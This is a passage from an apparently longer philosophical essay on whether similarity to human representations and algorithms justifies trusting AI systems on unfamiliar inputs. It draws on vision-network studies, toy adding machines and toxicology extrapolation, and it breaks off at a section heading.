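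Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in a second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural images. They tested hundreds of networks from a public library. Of these, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people, and another four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), predicted the neurons' activity no better than MobileNetV3 (2019). Among the less accurate networks, prediction scores improved with accuracy and with the amount of training data. Among the more accurate ones, none of the design choices Linsley and colleagues examined, including the number of layers and the type of network, explained the differences in score.

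Linsley and colleagues suggest that the newer networks rely on different features of the images than people do. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a picture they thought most useful for recognising the object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. The closest match came from a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a network. It captured about half the variance in people's marks. More accurate networks matched people less well and often used backgrounds or watermarks.

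This counts against the idea that harder tasks allow only one kind of solution. However, a defender of Yamins can reply that the primate brain didn't evolve to sort ImageNet photographs, and that the last few points of accuracy depend on skills no monkey needs. Linsley and colleagues partly agree, since they expect better models of vision to come from training on data and learning principles closer to those that shape biological vision. The disagreement is then largely about which problem the brain solves, and a network's accuracy at recognising objects doesn't settle that.

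The decline is also avoidable. Linsley and colleagues also describe harmonization, which trains a network to base its decisions on the parts of an image that people marked. Harmonized networks predicted inferotemporal neurons better, and their sensitivity to adversarial attacks was more like that of people. Adversarial images are very unlike ordinary training data, so this is some evidence that matching what people look at makes a network's behaviour more humanlike on unfamiliar inputs. The improvement came from changing which features the network used, without making its parts any more like neurons.

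### Measuring representational similarity

Another method, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitted weights and can compare a network with people whose neurons nobody has recorded. Researchers choose n images and make a table of how similarly the network represents each pair, usually measured as the correlation between the two patterns of activity in one layer. They make a second table from the judgments of people, who may rate pairs on a scale from 0 to 10 or arrange pictures on a screen with similar ones close together. Each table covers n(n − 1)/2 different pairs. The score is the correlation between the two tables, so it is high if the pairs the network represents most similarly are also the pairs people judge most similar.

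The human table in these studies comes from what people say and do, so it is indirect evidence about the representations in their heads. A single correlation can also hide large differences. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people with VGG-16, an older network that neuroscientists often use as a model of vision, and found a correlation of 0.55 between their tables of similarities. To examine what produced that correlation, they used choices in the odd-one-out task, the same kind of human data that Avitan and Golan fitted. They reduced the choices to 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network, such as "food-related" or "round". They then removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most to each choice.

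People relied mainly on dimensions that describe what a thing is, while the network relied more on dimensions that describe how it looks or that mix the two. In a sizeable fraction of cases, the network and people picked the same odd one out using different dimensions. The network also had a dimension that seemed to stand for animals, but some pictures of cages and mesh scored highly on it and some pictures of animals scored very low. Four other networks were also biased towards appearance, though the bias was smaller for CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Observers who agree for different reasons may disagree on unusual pictures, and a similarity score from ordinary photographs would not predict this.

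It also matters where in the network the match occurs. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that several kinds of network agreed well with human judgments of shapes, but at different depths. The best match was always in the final layer of convolutional networks and in the middle layers of transformers trained on images and text. These transformers therefore continue processing the input through many more layers after the point where they most resemble people.

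### AligNet

If humanlike representations help on unfamiliar images, giving them to a network should improve its performance on those images. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called AligNet. Standard vision networks are good at grouping close relatives, such as breeds of dog, but poor at grouping by broader categories. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people say the starfish is the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on features such as background colour and texture.

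The obvious remedy is to train networks on the millions of human odd-one-out judgments that already exist. These cover only a few thousand images, however, and Lampinen and Greff explain that powerful networks overfit such a small set and lose many of their earlier skills. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore began with a "teacher", a large network called SigLIP-So400m. They left its weights alone and learned only a transformation of its output,

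x′ = Wx + b,

where x is the list of numbers that represents an image. They chose W and b so that the similarities between the transformed images would reproduce people's choices, including how uncertain people were. A penalty on W kept the transformation from disturbing the teacher's existing sense of which images were close neighbours. Its agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%, against a ceiling of about 67% set by disagreements among people.

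The adjusted teacher then stood in for human participants. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and made ten million sets of three pictures, usually two from one cluster and one from another. For each set, the teacher gave a probability for each possible answer. They trained other networks, the "students", to produce similar probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

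The researchers tested the students on new judgments from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original networks had chosen the same odd one out as the majority of people in 36% to 57% of cases. After the training, they did so in 66% to 69% of cases, more often than a typical participant, who agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The students also tended to be less certain about the sets that took people longer to answer.

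Some of this gain could have come simply from copying a powerful teacher. To check this, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues ran a control experiment, reported in the 2024 preprint of the same paper, in which they trained students on the teacher's similarities from before it was adjusted to human choices. The results below are again for pictures from broadly different categories. The first network learned from labelled photographs, the second from photographs alone and the third from photographs with text.

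| Student network | Original | Trained on the unadjusted teacher | Trained with AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

Copying the unadjusted teacher accounted for well over half of ViT-B's improvement but made DINOv2 less like people. The human judgments made a clear difference for all three models.

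The tests on unfamiliar images measured whether networks gave the right label. In one group of four tests, called BREEDS, a simple classifier on top of a network is trained to recognise dogs from some breeds, such as Dalmatians, and then tested on others, such as poodles. AligNet improved every network on all four. But the pictures for both BREEDS and AligNet come from ImageNet, so the poodles were probably new to the classifier but not to the network underneath.

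ImageNet-A is a harder test, made up of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people find easier. AligNet raised accuracy on it by 5.6 percentage points on average and by as much as 9.5, but after the training ViT-B still classified only 15% of these photographs correctly, compared with 78% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The gains were smaller on pictures with noise or blur and on sketches and sculptures, where the SigLIP networks became slightly worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues had expected something like this, because clearer concepts don't help much when the problem is image quality.

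AligNet's training signal covers only the similarities between a network's final representations, so the network doesn't have to reach them by the steps people use to recognise things. The method helps because the classifier on top, which takes a weighted sum of the features, gives similar answers for images with similar representations. In the original ViT-B, lizards were close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture or colouring. After AligNet they were close to other animals, so a rule for "animal" learned from dogs was more likely to extend to lizards.

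This counts against the view that only a complete match of algorithm has any value on unfamiliar inputs. It doesn't show that the algorithm is irrelevant, because representations are part of Marr's algorithmic level, and AligNet brought models' representations only somewhat closer to people's. How far the benefit extends depends on the steps that use the representations. The six-digit cash register and the careful cashier both write their totals in Arabic numerals, so they would get a perfect score for representational similarity on every basket in the corner shop. Their totals would still differ at 10,000, where the cashier adds another digit and the register goes back to zero.

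## The same algorithm: why it would support prediction, and under what conditions

If two systems used the same representations and the same steps, we might expect them to agree on new inputs too.

1. An algorithm fixes an output for every input in its domain, which is the set of inputs it can take.
2. The domain usually contains inputs that nobody has tried.
3. Two systems that run the same algorithm therefore give the same output for every input in the domain, including the untried ones.
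4. This system and people run the same algorithm.
5. So on an untried input in the domain, this system will give the output that a person would give.

The first premise follows from what an algorithm is. Column addition gives an answer for 675 + 158 even if nobody has added those numbers before, whereas a record of past answers has no entry for a new sum. The fourth premise is much harder to establish because it is a factual claim about a particular system and particular people. Even if all the premises are true, the argument shows only that a matching algorithm would be sufficient, not that it is necessary.

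### Three adders

Suppose we have three adding machines. The table adder looks up its answers in a stored table of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The carrying adder works through the columns from right to left and carries whenever a column totals ten or more. The short-carry adder also works from right to left, but it carries only from the units column. It writes the total of the leading column in full, and in any column between the units and leading columns it writes only the last digit of the total.

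All three machines answer all 10,000 sums correctly. For 47 + 85, the short-carry adder gets 12 in the units column, writes 2 and carries 1. It then gets 13 in the tens column and writes it in full, which makes 132. The tens column is always the leading one in sums of this size, so the machine never has a carry to drop.

The table adder has no answer for 675 + 158. The carrying adder gets 13 in the units column, 13 in the tens and 8 in the hundreds, and gives 833. The short-carry adder writes 3 in the tens column but drops the carry, so it gives 733.

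Anyone who knew how the short-carry adder works could have predicted this, as well as which sums it gets wrong and by how much. It fails whenever the last two digits of the two numbers add up to 100 or more, and its answer is then exactly 100 too low. This happens for 4,950 of the 10,000 possible combinations of last two digits, so the machine gets 49.5% of three-digit sums wrong after getting everything smaller right.

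Knowing the algorithm can be just as useful with a real program. Dawson's (2013) cognitive science textbook *Mind, Body, World* describes ELIZA, a 1966 conversation program whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. Some users were very hard to convince that it wasn't human. ELIZA looked for keywords and put fragments of the user's sentence into ready-made templates. Someone who knows this can predict that if a user confessed to being worried about a glorp, ELIZA would probably work the glorp into its reply, whereas a human therapist would ask what a glorp was.

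The adders also show that "the same steps" is ambiguous. People usually write the leading column in full, and we could build the carrying adder to do the same. It would then go through the same states as the short-carry adder on every two-digit sum. The two adders would correspond perfectly on all 10,000 input pairs under Buller's test for strong equivalence, which matches the intermediate states of two procedures. The adders differ only in how they treat a carry from a column between the units and the leading one, and two-digit sums have no such column.

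The third premise therefore requires the two systems to share a whole rule, including the parts that familiar inputs never use. Recording a machine's steps on familiar inputs is still better than recording only its outputs, since it would expose the table adder at once. But the recorded steps, like the recorded outputs, are only a sample. To tell the other two machines apart without trying a longer sum, an engineer would have to find the part that handles the middle columns and work out what it would do.

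### What has to stay the same

Two systems can share the whole rule and still give different answers to the same question, for example because they encode the question differently. Many Europeans write the figure 1 with a long upstroke, and an American clerk may take it for a 7. If a scanner reads a handwritten number as 158 and the clerk reads it as 758, and both correctly add 675, the scanner will get 833 and the clerk 1,433. Unfamiliar inputs make such differences more likely, because two ways of reading that agree on clear handwriting may disagree on a scrawl.

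The systems also need the same stored knowledge. A child who carries correctly but believes that 5 + 8 makes 14 will get 834 for 675 + 158, and will be right on every sum that doesn't put a 5 and an 8 in the same column. Different parameters, the adjustable numbers in a rule, can also lead to different answers. Two doctors may both order a scan when the risk of a tumour passes a threshold, yet treat the same patient differently because one sets the threshold at 2% and the other at 5%.

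Dawson reports Allen Newell's observation that a system's data should change quickly, its stored programs more slowly, and its architecture more slowly still. Matches in stored knowledge are therefore likely to go out of date first. A system that matched its users' knowledge in January may not match it in June, though both still work the same way.

The functional architecture must also impose the same limits. The rule for carrying applies to numbers of any length, but any physical machine has limited room to store them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that a personal computer can mimic any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited storage, but only until its memory runs out. The six-digit register's failure at 10,000 may be only a limit of this kind.

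People reach their limits more gradually. Suppose someone makes a slip in one column out of every hundred. They will get about 97% of three-digit sums right but only 67% of 40-digit sums, even before allowing for tiredness or losing their place. A computer that followed the same rule with a reliable memory would get nearly all of them right. If we knew that the two shared an algorithm, we could work out what the person was trying to write on a long sum, but we would also need to know about their memory and attention to predict what they actually wrote.

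For this reason Dawson, following Pylyshyn, calls two systems strongly equivalent only if they share an architecture as well as a function and an algorithm. This standard is stricter than requiring the same steps, and we need it to predict mistakes. It doesn't require a brain, since a program could imitate human memory by losing carries as often as people do.

People also switch algorithms. To add 998 and 457, many would move 2 from one number to the other and add 1,000 to 455 instead of carrying. To add 40-digit numbers, they would probably use a calculator. A machine that matched their carrying would still predict the right answer in both cases, but it would poorly predict how long they took or what mistakes they made.

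Dawson describes a case in which a small change of instructions seems to have caused a switch. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues had people memorise a map of an island with seven marked places, picture it, and move their attention from one place to another. The time they took rose steadily with the distance, as if they were scanning a mental picture at a constant speed. In a 1981 dissertation, Liam Bannon had people move their attention between two places and then give the compass direction from the second back to the first. His instructions did not encourage them to think of the task as scanning, and their times did not rise with distance.

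Psychologists still disagree about what people do when they picture a map. Whatever the answer, a model that scanned at constant speed would have matched people in Kosslyn's task and failed to match them in Bannon's, even though Bannon's task was only a variation on Kosslyn's.

A defender of the argument could treat the choice of method as part of the algorithm, so that two systems match only if they also switch methods at the same points. Encoding, stored knowledge and memory limits could be added in the same way. Each addition makes the conclusion safer but the match harder to establish, and requiring all of them would be nearly as demanding as requiring a complete copy of a brain. A match of algorithm is useful to the extent that we can establish it with much less knowledge than a complete copy would require.

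The first premise has to change for systems that behave partly at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Turing's deterministic machines, in which each state determines the next, with stochastic ones, in which each state determines only the probabilities of what comes next. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and people answer the same question differently on different days. Two such systems running the same algorithm have the same probability of giving each answer, but they may still answer differently on a given occasion. If both say yes 70% of the time and no 30% of the time, and their choices are independent, they will agree only 58% of the time. A single disagreement on a new input is therefore weak evidence that the algorithms differ.

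### Agreement without the same algorithm

An experiment on very small networks bears on whether a match of algorithm is necessary. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) trained 100 networks to compute 2x + 2 for inputs from −50 to 50. One way to do this is to double the input and then add 2 (2·x + 2). Another is to add 1 and then double the result (2·(x + 1)). They wanted to find out which of these each network's method more closely resembled.

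The procedures 2·x + 2 and 2·(x + 1) give the same output for every x, so Morrison and colleagues looked at which function the networks learned fastest next. A network that uses 2·x + 2 can reach 4·x + 2 by changing only the multiplier, but it needs two changes to reach 4·x + 4. A network that uses 2·(x + 1) can reach 4·x + 4 by changing only the multiplier, which gives 4·(x + 1), but it needs two changes to reach 4·x + 2, which it would have to compute as 4·(x + 0.5).

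Morrison and colleagues trained each network further on six pairs of functions like this one and recorded which function in each pair it learned faster. They assigned a network to an algorithm if at least five of the six results matched it. By this rule, 13 networks used something like 2·x + 2, 54 used something like 2·(x + 1), and 33 were unassigned. If each result had been a coin toss, they would have expected to assign about 22 networks instead of 67.

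The networks' accuracy was not significantly related to the assigned algorithm on the training range, on inputs from 50 to 150, or on inputs from 500 to 600. So if someone only wants a network to agree with a person on unfamiliar numbers, it doesn't matter if the network adds first and the person doubles first. This is a counterexample to the claim that only a match of algorithm would justify trusting a system on unfamiliar inputs.

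The difference does matter for further learning. If we trained both kinds of network on 4x + 2, they would improve at different speeds and so make different errors along the way. People never stop learning, so if we want a system to keep matching a person once both start learning a new task, we have a reason to care which algorithm it started with.

The choice of procedure can also matter on a machine with tight limits. For example, a calculator might hold only three digits and stop with an error if a number outgrows them. Given −500, a calculator that doubles first gets −1,000 and stops. One that adds 1 first gets −499, then doubles it to get −998, the right answer. The two procedures are mathematically equivalent, but on a real machine they give the same answer only if every intermediate result fits.

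Morrison and colleagues found similar divisions among networks trained to sort images by shape and other features. The training labels put four shapes, such as squares, circles, ellipses and capsules, into two groups. A network could learn one joint detector for each group or a separate detector for each shape. To find out which it had learned, the researchers changed the grouping, because a network with separate detectors should learn the new one faster. Of 60 networks trained on flat shapes, they classified 29 as having joint detectors and 24 as having separate ones. With three-dimensional scenes, the numbers were 20 and 36.

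Accuracy again did not distinguish the types. But these algorithms, unlike the two for 2x + 2, are not mathematically guaranteed to agree on every input. A network with a single detector for both squares and circles might respond to a hexagon quite differently from one with a separate detector for each. Morrison and colleagues report no test with a new shape, so their image experiments don't show that the difference is harmless on unfamiliar inputs.

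It's also uncertain whether speed of learning reveals a network's algorithm. Morrison and colleagues built a tiny network by hand whose parts double the input and then add 2. With the usual training method, which adjusts weights to reduce error, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, as expected for that algorithm. When the training also pulled the weights towards one another, the same network learned 4x + 4 faster, so their test wrongly indicated the other algorithm.

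They accept that this leaves a choice about what determines a network's algorithm. If its parts do, speed of learning is at best a fallible clue. If speed of learning does, the algorithm depends partly on how someone would train the network next. Going by the parts makes more sense for predicting outputs while the weights stay fixed, because later training plays no role in producing those outputs. However, the standard ways of examining parts did little to distinguish the 100 networks. Morrison and colleagues could read both 2x and x + 1 from all three hidden layers, which is unsurprising because both values are simple transformations of the input.

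### Proof and tested limits

Trust can rest on proof instead of likeness to people. Programmers can prove that a sorting program puts any list in order, including lists nobody has tried. Such a proof requires an exact statement of what counts as a correct output, which exists for sorting but not for writing a letter of condolence.

Engineers often rely on tested limits where they have no such proof. A lift has a plate giving its maximum load, and passengers can trust the lift within that limit without knowing what would happen at twice the weight. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) takes a similar approach to medicine. It argues that trust in these models should rest on rigorous validation and on studies of how they affect the decisions doctors and patients make together, rather than on techniques for explaining the models' predictions.

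Validation supports predictions about patients like those in the studies. For other patients, a hospital has to validate the model again or stop using it, so this kind of trust depends on recognising when an input falls outside the tested range. The table adder signals this automatically by giving no answer. It is the crudest of the three machines, but its failure on 675 + 158 is the less dangerous of the two, because a user would notice a missing answer but could mistake 733 for the correct one.

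We could make the short-carry adder equally safe, without knowing how it adds, by adding a device that rejects any number above 99. But an X-ray or a legal question that is unlike the ones in the tests is much harder to detect than a number that is too large, because it may differ in a way that nobody thought to check. Even a rough idea of the algorithm could then help by suggesting which differences are likely to matter.

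### Are networks already understood?

Some researchers think we already know how neural networks work. If they are right, we would have little left to discover by searching for the networks' algorithms. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that we know a network's structure because people designed and built it, and that we also know its purpose and the mathematical function its makers want it to approximate. They object to calling networks black boxes, and say that the word "understanding" is now used to sell AI by making it mysterious. They add that all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, behave in ways we can't predict or control, yet experts still understand them.

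One argument is that facts about Marr's computational and implementational levels leave out the algorithm, which is what a chess player would most want to know about a chess program. Suppose you had to beat such a program. You know that it is designed to win (the computational level), and you have the computer it runs on in front of you (the implementational level). It would help much more to learn that the program searches only three moves ahead, because you could then prepare a threat that takes four. If it instead looked up stored positions, you could play a few unusual moves to reach a position it had not stored.

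Both are facts about the program's algorithm, and both help predict what it will do in new positions. You could find the search depth without reading the code, by setting longer and longer traps. You would then know only one feature of the algorithm, which suggests that partial knowledge can be useful.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view to Guest and colleagues. It describes networks as grown rather than built, and says researchers typically don't know how their models perform a given task. The two accounts are partly compatible. People choose a network's layout and training method, but training sets the weights, and no designer decides what procedure those weights carry out. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against what it calls the "Re-description Fallacy". Describing a language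 model as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication may be accurate, but it can't settle disputes about the model's causal mechanisms.

Guest and colleagues could make a stronger reply than the comparison with pendulums. They could say that complete knowledge of the implementation is enough to predict any output, one input at a time. Anyone who has a network's weights can run it on a new input and see what it does, apart from any random choices. Similarly, an engineer with a wiring diagram of the short-carry adder could trace 675 + 158 through it and get 733 without describing its algorithm.

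People have to decide whether to trust a system before most of its inputs have arrived. Tracing an adding system's wiring gives us its answer to only one sum at a time, but knowing that it drops carries lets us predict every sum it will get wrong and by how much. Tracing the wiring also doesn't show what a person would write, and we have no wiring diagram of a person to compare it with.

The makers' intentions don't determine which function a network computes either. The makers of the short-carry adder would say they built it to add.

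Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that successful prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding, and that interpreting networks with billions of parameters is an unsolved problem. Guest and colleagues are right that such gaps in our knowledge are ordinary and don't make a network mysterious. But whatever we call the missing knowledge, if we could use it to identify which unfamiliar inputs cause trouble, lacking it makes it harder to decide whether to trust the system.

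### Matching people, mistakes included

The argument's conclusion is about what a person would do, whether or not the person is right. A pupil who has practised only two-digit sums, and who handles longer ones in the same way as the short-carry adder, would write 733 for 675 + 158 instead of 833. The short-carry adder predicts this pupil's answers perfectly, although it gets nearly half of all three-digit sums wrong. The carrying adder, which gets them all right, predicts the pupil's answers poorly. The short-carry adder would therefore be more useful to a teacher planning a lesson, though a bank would have more use for the carrying adder.

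A pupil can learn to carry properly, but some human errors persist after correction. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in opposite directions. Dawson uses it as an example of a process that knowledge doesn't influence, since the lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. A system that matched human vision in both algorithm and architecture would still represent one line as longer, even after someone gave it the correct measurements. That would help a road-sign designer anticipate what drivers will misjudge, but a ruler would be more useful to a surveyor, who needs the true lengths.

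## Partial matches: what the study of extrapolation says

At best, an artificial system will share only some of people's processing steps, knowledge, memory limits and ways of reading an input. Toxicologists have a similar problem when they feed a chemical to rats to find out whether it would harm people, because rats are like people in only some ways. Philosophers of science call this kind of inference extrapolation. They usually call the rat a "model" and the human population the "target", but "stand-in" is clearer here because "model" often means an AI system.

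The simplest way to extrapolate is to assume that what holds for the stand-in also holds for the target unless we know a reason to think otherwise. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this simple induction in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Sean Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, that this has the odd consequence of making extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least, since someone who has barely studied either system won't have noticed any differences. Anyone who trusts a new AI system just because its answers have looked human so far is relying on simple induction.

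### The extrapolator's circle

A better justification would show that the two systems work alike in the respects that matter. Suppose a chemical gives rats cancer by damaging their DNA. To check that people work the same way, we would have to find out whether the chemical damages human DNA and whether that damage causes cancer in people. But if we knew both, we would already know that the chemical causes cancer in people, and we wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. LaFollette and Shanks first raised the problem in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research* (1995), according to Khosrowi's *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (2021).

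Anyone who wants to rely on an AI system because it is like a person may face the same circle. To show that the system follows the same steps as a person on unfamiliar inputs, we seem to need to know what it does on those inputs, but if we knew that, we could judge its behaviour directly.

Khosrowi argues that the problem is a matter of degree, and renames it the extrapolator's bind. What we learn about the target may leave the stand-in with only a little to contribute. He suggests asking how much our conclusion, or our confidence in it, would change if the evidence from the stand-in had been different. If neither would change, we aren't extrapolating, and if they would change only a little, we are, but perhaps not successfully.

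### Comparative process tracing

Steel avoids the circle with a method he calls comparative process tracing. We first learn the whole mechanism in the stand-in, where we can experiment freely. We then work out at which stages the target is likely to differ, and compare the two systems only at those stages. Where possible, we choose a stage late in the process.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains the preference for late stages with a chain of causes:

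C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

C is exposure to a chemical, Y is cancer, and the other letters are steps in between. Suppose the two species are likely to differ only at Z and E, and that C can affect Y only through E, which makes E a bottleneck. We can then skip Z and check whether a change in C produces the expected change in E in the target, without tracing the full chain there. If it does, the change must have got through Z, so any differences before E are too small to matter. If it doesn't, something earlier in the chain has blocked it.

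The method supports only a modest conclusion. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, explains that Steel's formal result covers whether a cause promotes an effect in the target, but not how strongly. The result also requires that the mechanism has no pathways with opposing effects, and that it works in at least some members of the target population. Russo objects that several mechanisms could fit the same data, so we may correctly conclude that the chemical causes cancer in people without knowing how.

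### Aflatoxin in mice, rats and people

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by moulds that grow on crops such as peanuts and maize. Tolerance varies enormously between species. Eaton, Williams and Coulombe (2025), in *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1*, report that 8 parts per billion in the diet caused liver tumours in 70% of rainbow trout within a year, while a standard strain of laboratory mouse developed none at 150,000 parts per billion. Aflatoxin also causes liver cancer in rats. People exposed to it had more liver cancer too, but many of them carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers could not ethically feed aflatoxin to volunteers, so they needed to know whether people were more like rats or mice.

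Aflatoxin does little harm until the liver oxidises it into an unstable compound called an epoxide. Enzymes can neutralise the epoxide by attaching glutathione to it. Any epoxide that is not neutralised may bind to DNA and form complexes called adducts, which lead to mutations and sometimes to cancer.

| Stage | Mouse | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the epoxide (human rate = 1) | about 5 | about 3 | 1 |
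| Neutralising it with glutathione | very effective | disputed | poor |
| Forming DNA adducts | low | high | high |
| Liver cancer from aflatoxin | adults highly resistant | yes | yes |

Eaton and colleagues describe the liver-extract experiments that produced the rates in the top row. Steel reports that the important difference between the species comes at a later stage, when mice neutralise the epoxide far better than rats or people do. A comparison of the earlier stage alone would have suggested that mice were the most vulnerable of the three. He also notes that aflatoxin caused the same type of mutation in living rats and in human cells in a dish. Researchers concluded that the rat was the better stand-in for people.

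Overall similarity would have been a poor guide here. *Rapid birth-death evolution and positive selection in detoxification-type glutathione S-transferases in mammals* reports that an enzyme called GSTA3 makes the mouse resistant. Mice bred without this enzyme are sensitive to the epoxide. The rat's version is 86% identical to the mouse's, yet it has almost no effect on the epoxide. When experimenters changed six of the rat enzyme's amino acids to match the mouse's, it became more active against the epoxide, though less so than the mouse's.

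Later research has complicated Steel's account. *Risk assessment of aflatoxins in food* (2020) ranks mice above rats, and rats above people, at attaching glutathione. But *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes* (2023) found that rat liver cells did this about as well as mouse cells and still formed many more adducts. If that is right, the stage at which Steel thought rats and mice differed can't fully explain why only rats get cancer. His conclusion survives because rats still resemble people more than mice do in the adducts themselves. An advantage of comparing late stages is that the comparison can succeed even if we are wrong about some of the earlier ones.

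Conclusions about the size of an effect are less secure. Trott reports that human cells formed more adducts than rats did, which suggested that the effect in rats was a lower limit for the effect in people. He adds that a sceptic would want a comparison with rat cells, because the rat figures came from living animals. A 2026 review, *Aflatoxin B1*, puts rat liver cells highest of the three for DNA adducts, so the lower limit looks doubtful. The yes-or-no conclusion has held up, as the International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies natural aflatoxins as carcinogenic to humans, according to a summary on the chemical safety database IPCS INCHEM.

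How much of this the rats contributed is debatable. Khosrowi notes that the link between aflatoxin and liver cancer in people remained after researchers allowed for hepatitis B, and that the philosopher Julian Reiss questions whether the research escaped the circle. By Khosrowi's later standard, the rats probably added more to researchers' confidence than to what they concluded.

### Shared parts and missed pathways

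A match at one stage can mislead if the target has another pathway that bypasses that stage. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes the trial of TGN1412, a drug that activates immune cells by binding to a receptor called CD28. The part of the receptor outside the cell has an identical sequence in people and in the monkeys used to test the drug. Six volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had caused the monkeys no observable harm, and they suffered a cytokine storm, a runaway immune reaction that damages organs.

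One proposed explanation is that the human cells that drove the reaction carry CD28, while the equivalent cells in monkeys do not. If so, people had the same mechanism as the monkeys plus an extra one, which checking the shared receptor would not have revealed.

Rats were also poor stand-ins for people in early research on statins, which lower cholesterol. The first statin had almost no effect on cholesterol in rats, and the company that had discovered it largely abandoned it. Akira Endo, who had led the discovery, kept working and found that the rat liver responds by making more of the enzyme the drug blocks, which cancels the effect. The drug worked in dogs and monkeys. The same species can therefore be a good guide to how people respond to one chemical but not another. Similarly, a system's likeness to people may justify trusting it on one task but not another.

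### Predicting what has never happened

Khosrowi mainly objects that comparative process tracing depends on evidence that is often unavailable. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so the task was to decide whether the poison had caused the cancer. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. Governments considering a new policy need predictive extrapolation, because neither the policy nor its effects exist yet where they want to introduce it.

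He gives the example of free bed nets, which reduce malaria only if people hang them over their beds. In some places, people have used them for fishing. In a region where nobody has ever had a net, statistics can't show whether people given nets would hang them, or whether hanging them would reduce infections, because there are no households with nets to compare. Handing some out would answer the question, but that would mean running the policy in the target region, which extrapolation is supposed to make unnecessary.

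Khosrowi accepts that the method avoids the circle in many cases. He objects only to combining it with the observational statistics that economists prefer, and he suggests other evidence. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, which checks one link in the chain without handing out any nets. They could also ask residents what they would do with a net, though people may misjudge or misreport their own future behaviour.

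Even if all the links are present in both places, their strengths may differ. Khosrowi writes the effect of a change in X on an outcome as

β + γW,

where W is some other factor that alters the effect and γ is how much it does so. Extra tuition, for example, might make schooling more effective in one town by helping pupils revise, but less effective in another where classmates look down on those who need it. Suppose β is 2 and W is 3 in both towns, while γ is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. The effect is then 5 in the first town and −1 in the second. A system could likewise consider all the factors that a person considers and still reach the opposite decision because it gives one of them a different weight.

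### From animals to language models

Trott is interested in the circle because he is concerned with how researchers study language models. Some cognitive scientists treat the models as "model organisms" for the human mind, but he observes that they have said much less about what conclusions this allows. He suggests that working through particular cases with the circle in mind might expose problems. His review doesn't work through a case, so it identifies the difficulty for language models but doesn't show how serious it is.

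Trott considers an inference from the language model to people. Deciding whether to trust a system usually requires the reverse, since we have a rough idea of what a person would do and want to know whether the system will do it too. People are then the stand-in and the system is the target. Steel's method requires us to learn the stand-in's mechanism first. That is easier in toxicology, where the stand-in is a rat and researchers can experiment on it far more freely than on a person. Here the stand-in is harder to study than the target, because researchers can record every internal value in a neural network and rerun the same input a thousand times, but they can't examine people this closely.

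### Which stages to check

Suppose a council wants a language model to decide appeals against parking fines as its officers would. An officer reads the driver's letter, works out what happened, and judges whether the driver could reasonably have moved the car. If not, the officer cancels the fine. The model has agreed with the officers on a thousand past appeals. Then a flood traps hundreds of cars in a car park, and the council receives letters unlike any it has seen.

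The officers' judgment about whether the driver could have moved the car is a bottleneck. To apply Steel's method, the council would have to find out whether the model makes a similar judgment internally, and whether that judgment is correct for a variety of letters. It wouldn't matter if the model read the letters differently from a human, as long as it reached the same judgment. The council would also have to check that the model's decision follows from the judgment, including how much weight the model gives it.

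The TGN1412 trial suggests also checking whether anything affects the model's decisions without passing through the judgment. For example, the model might also be more lenient towards polite letters. The thousand appeals would not have revealed this if most drivers with good excuses had written politely in the past. Testing the model on angry letters from drivers affected by flooding would reveal it.

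Comparing adducts saves toxicologists a great deal of time, because cancer may take decades to appear. For the council, the benefit is having less to test rather than saving time, since the model's decision arrives moments after any internal judgment. If a letter affects the decision only through a yes-or-no judgment, the last step has just two cases to check, however varied the letters are. But the model still has to make the right judgment about a flood, and agreement on past letters doesn't establish that it will.

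An unfamiliar input is a case of predictive extrapolation, so Khosrowi's objection applies to recordings of the model's activity on past appeals. If no past driver was trapped by water, the parts of the model that would respond to a flood may never have played a role. The short-carry adder's fault did not show up in two-digit sums for the same reason. Unlike the malaria researchers, the council can write a hundred imaginary letters about floods and run them through the model without affecting any real driver. This takes little effort, but it only tests situations that somebody has thought of. For the others, the council depends on a good list of the ways the model and the officers are likely to differ.

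### Why the list is harder to draw up for a network

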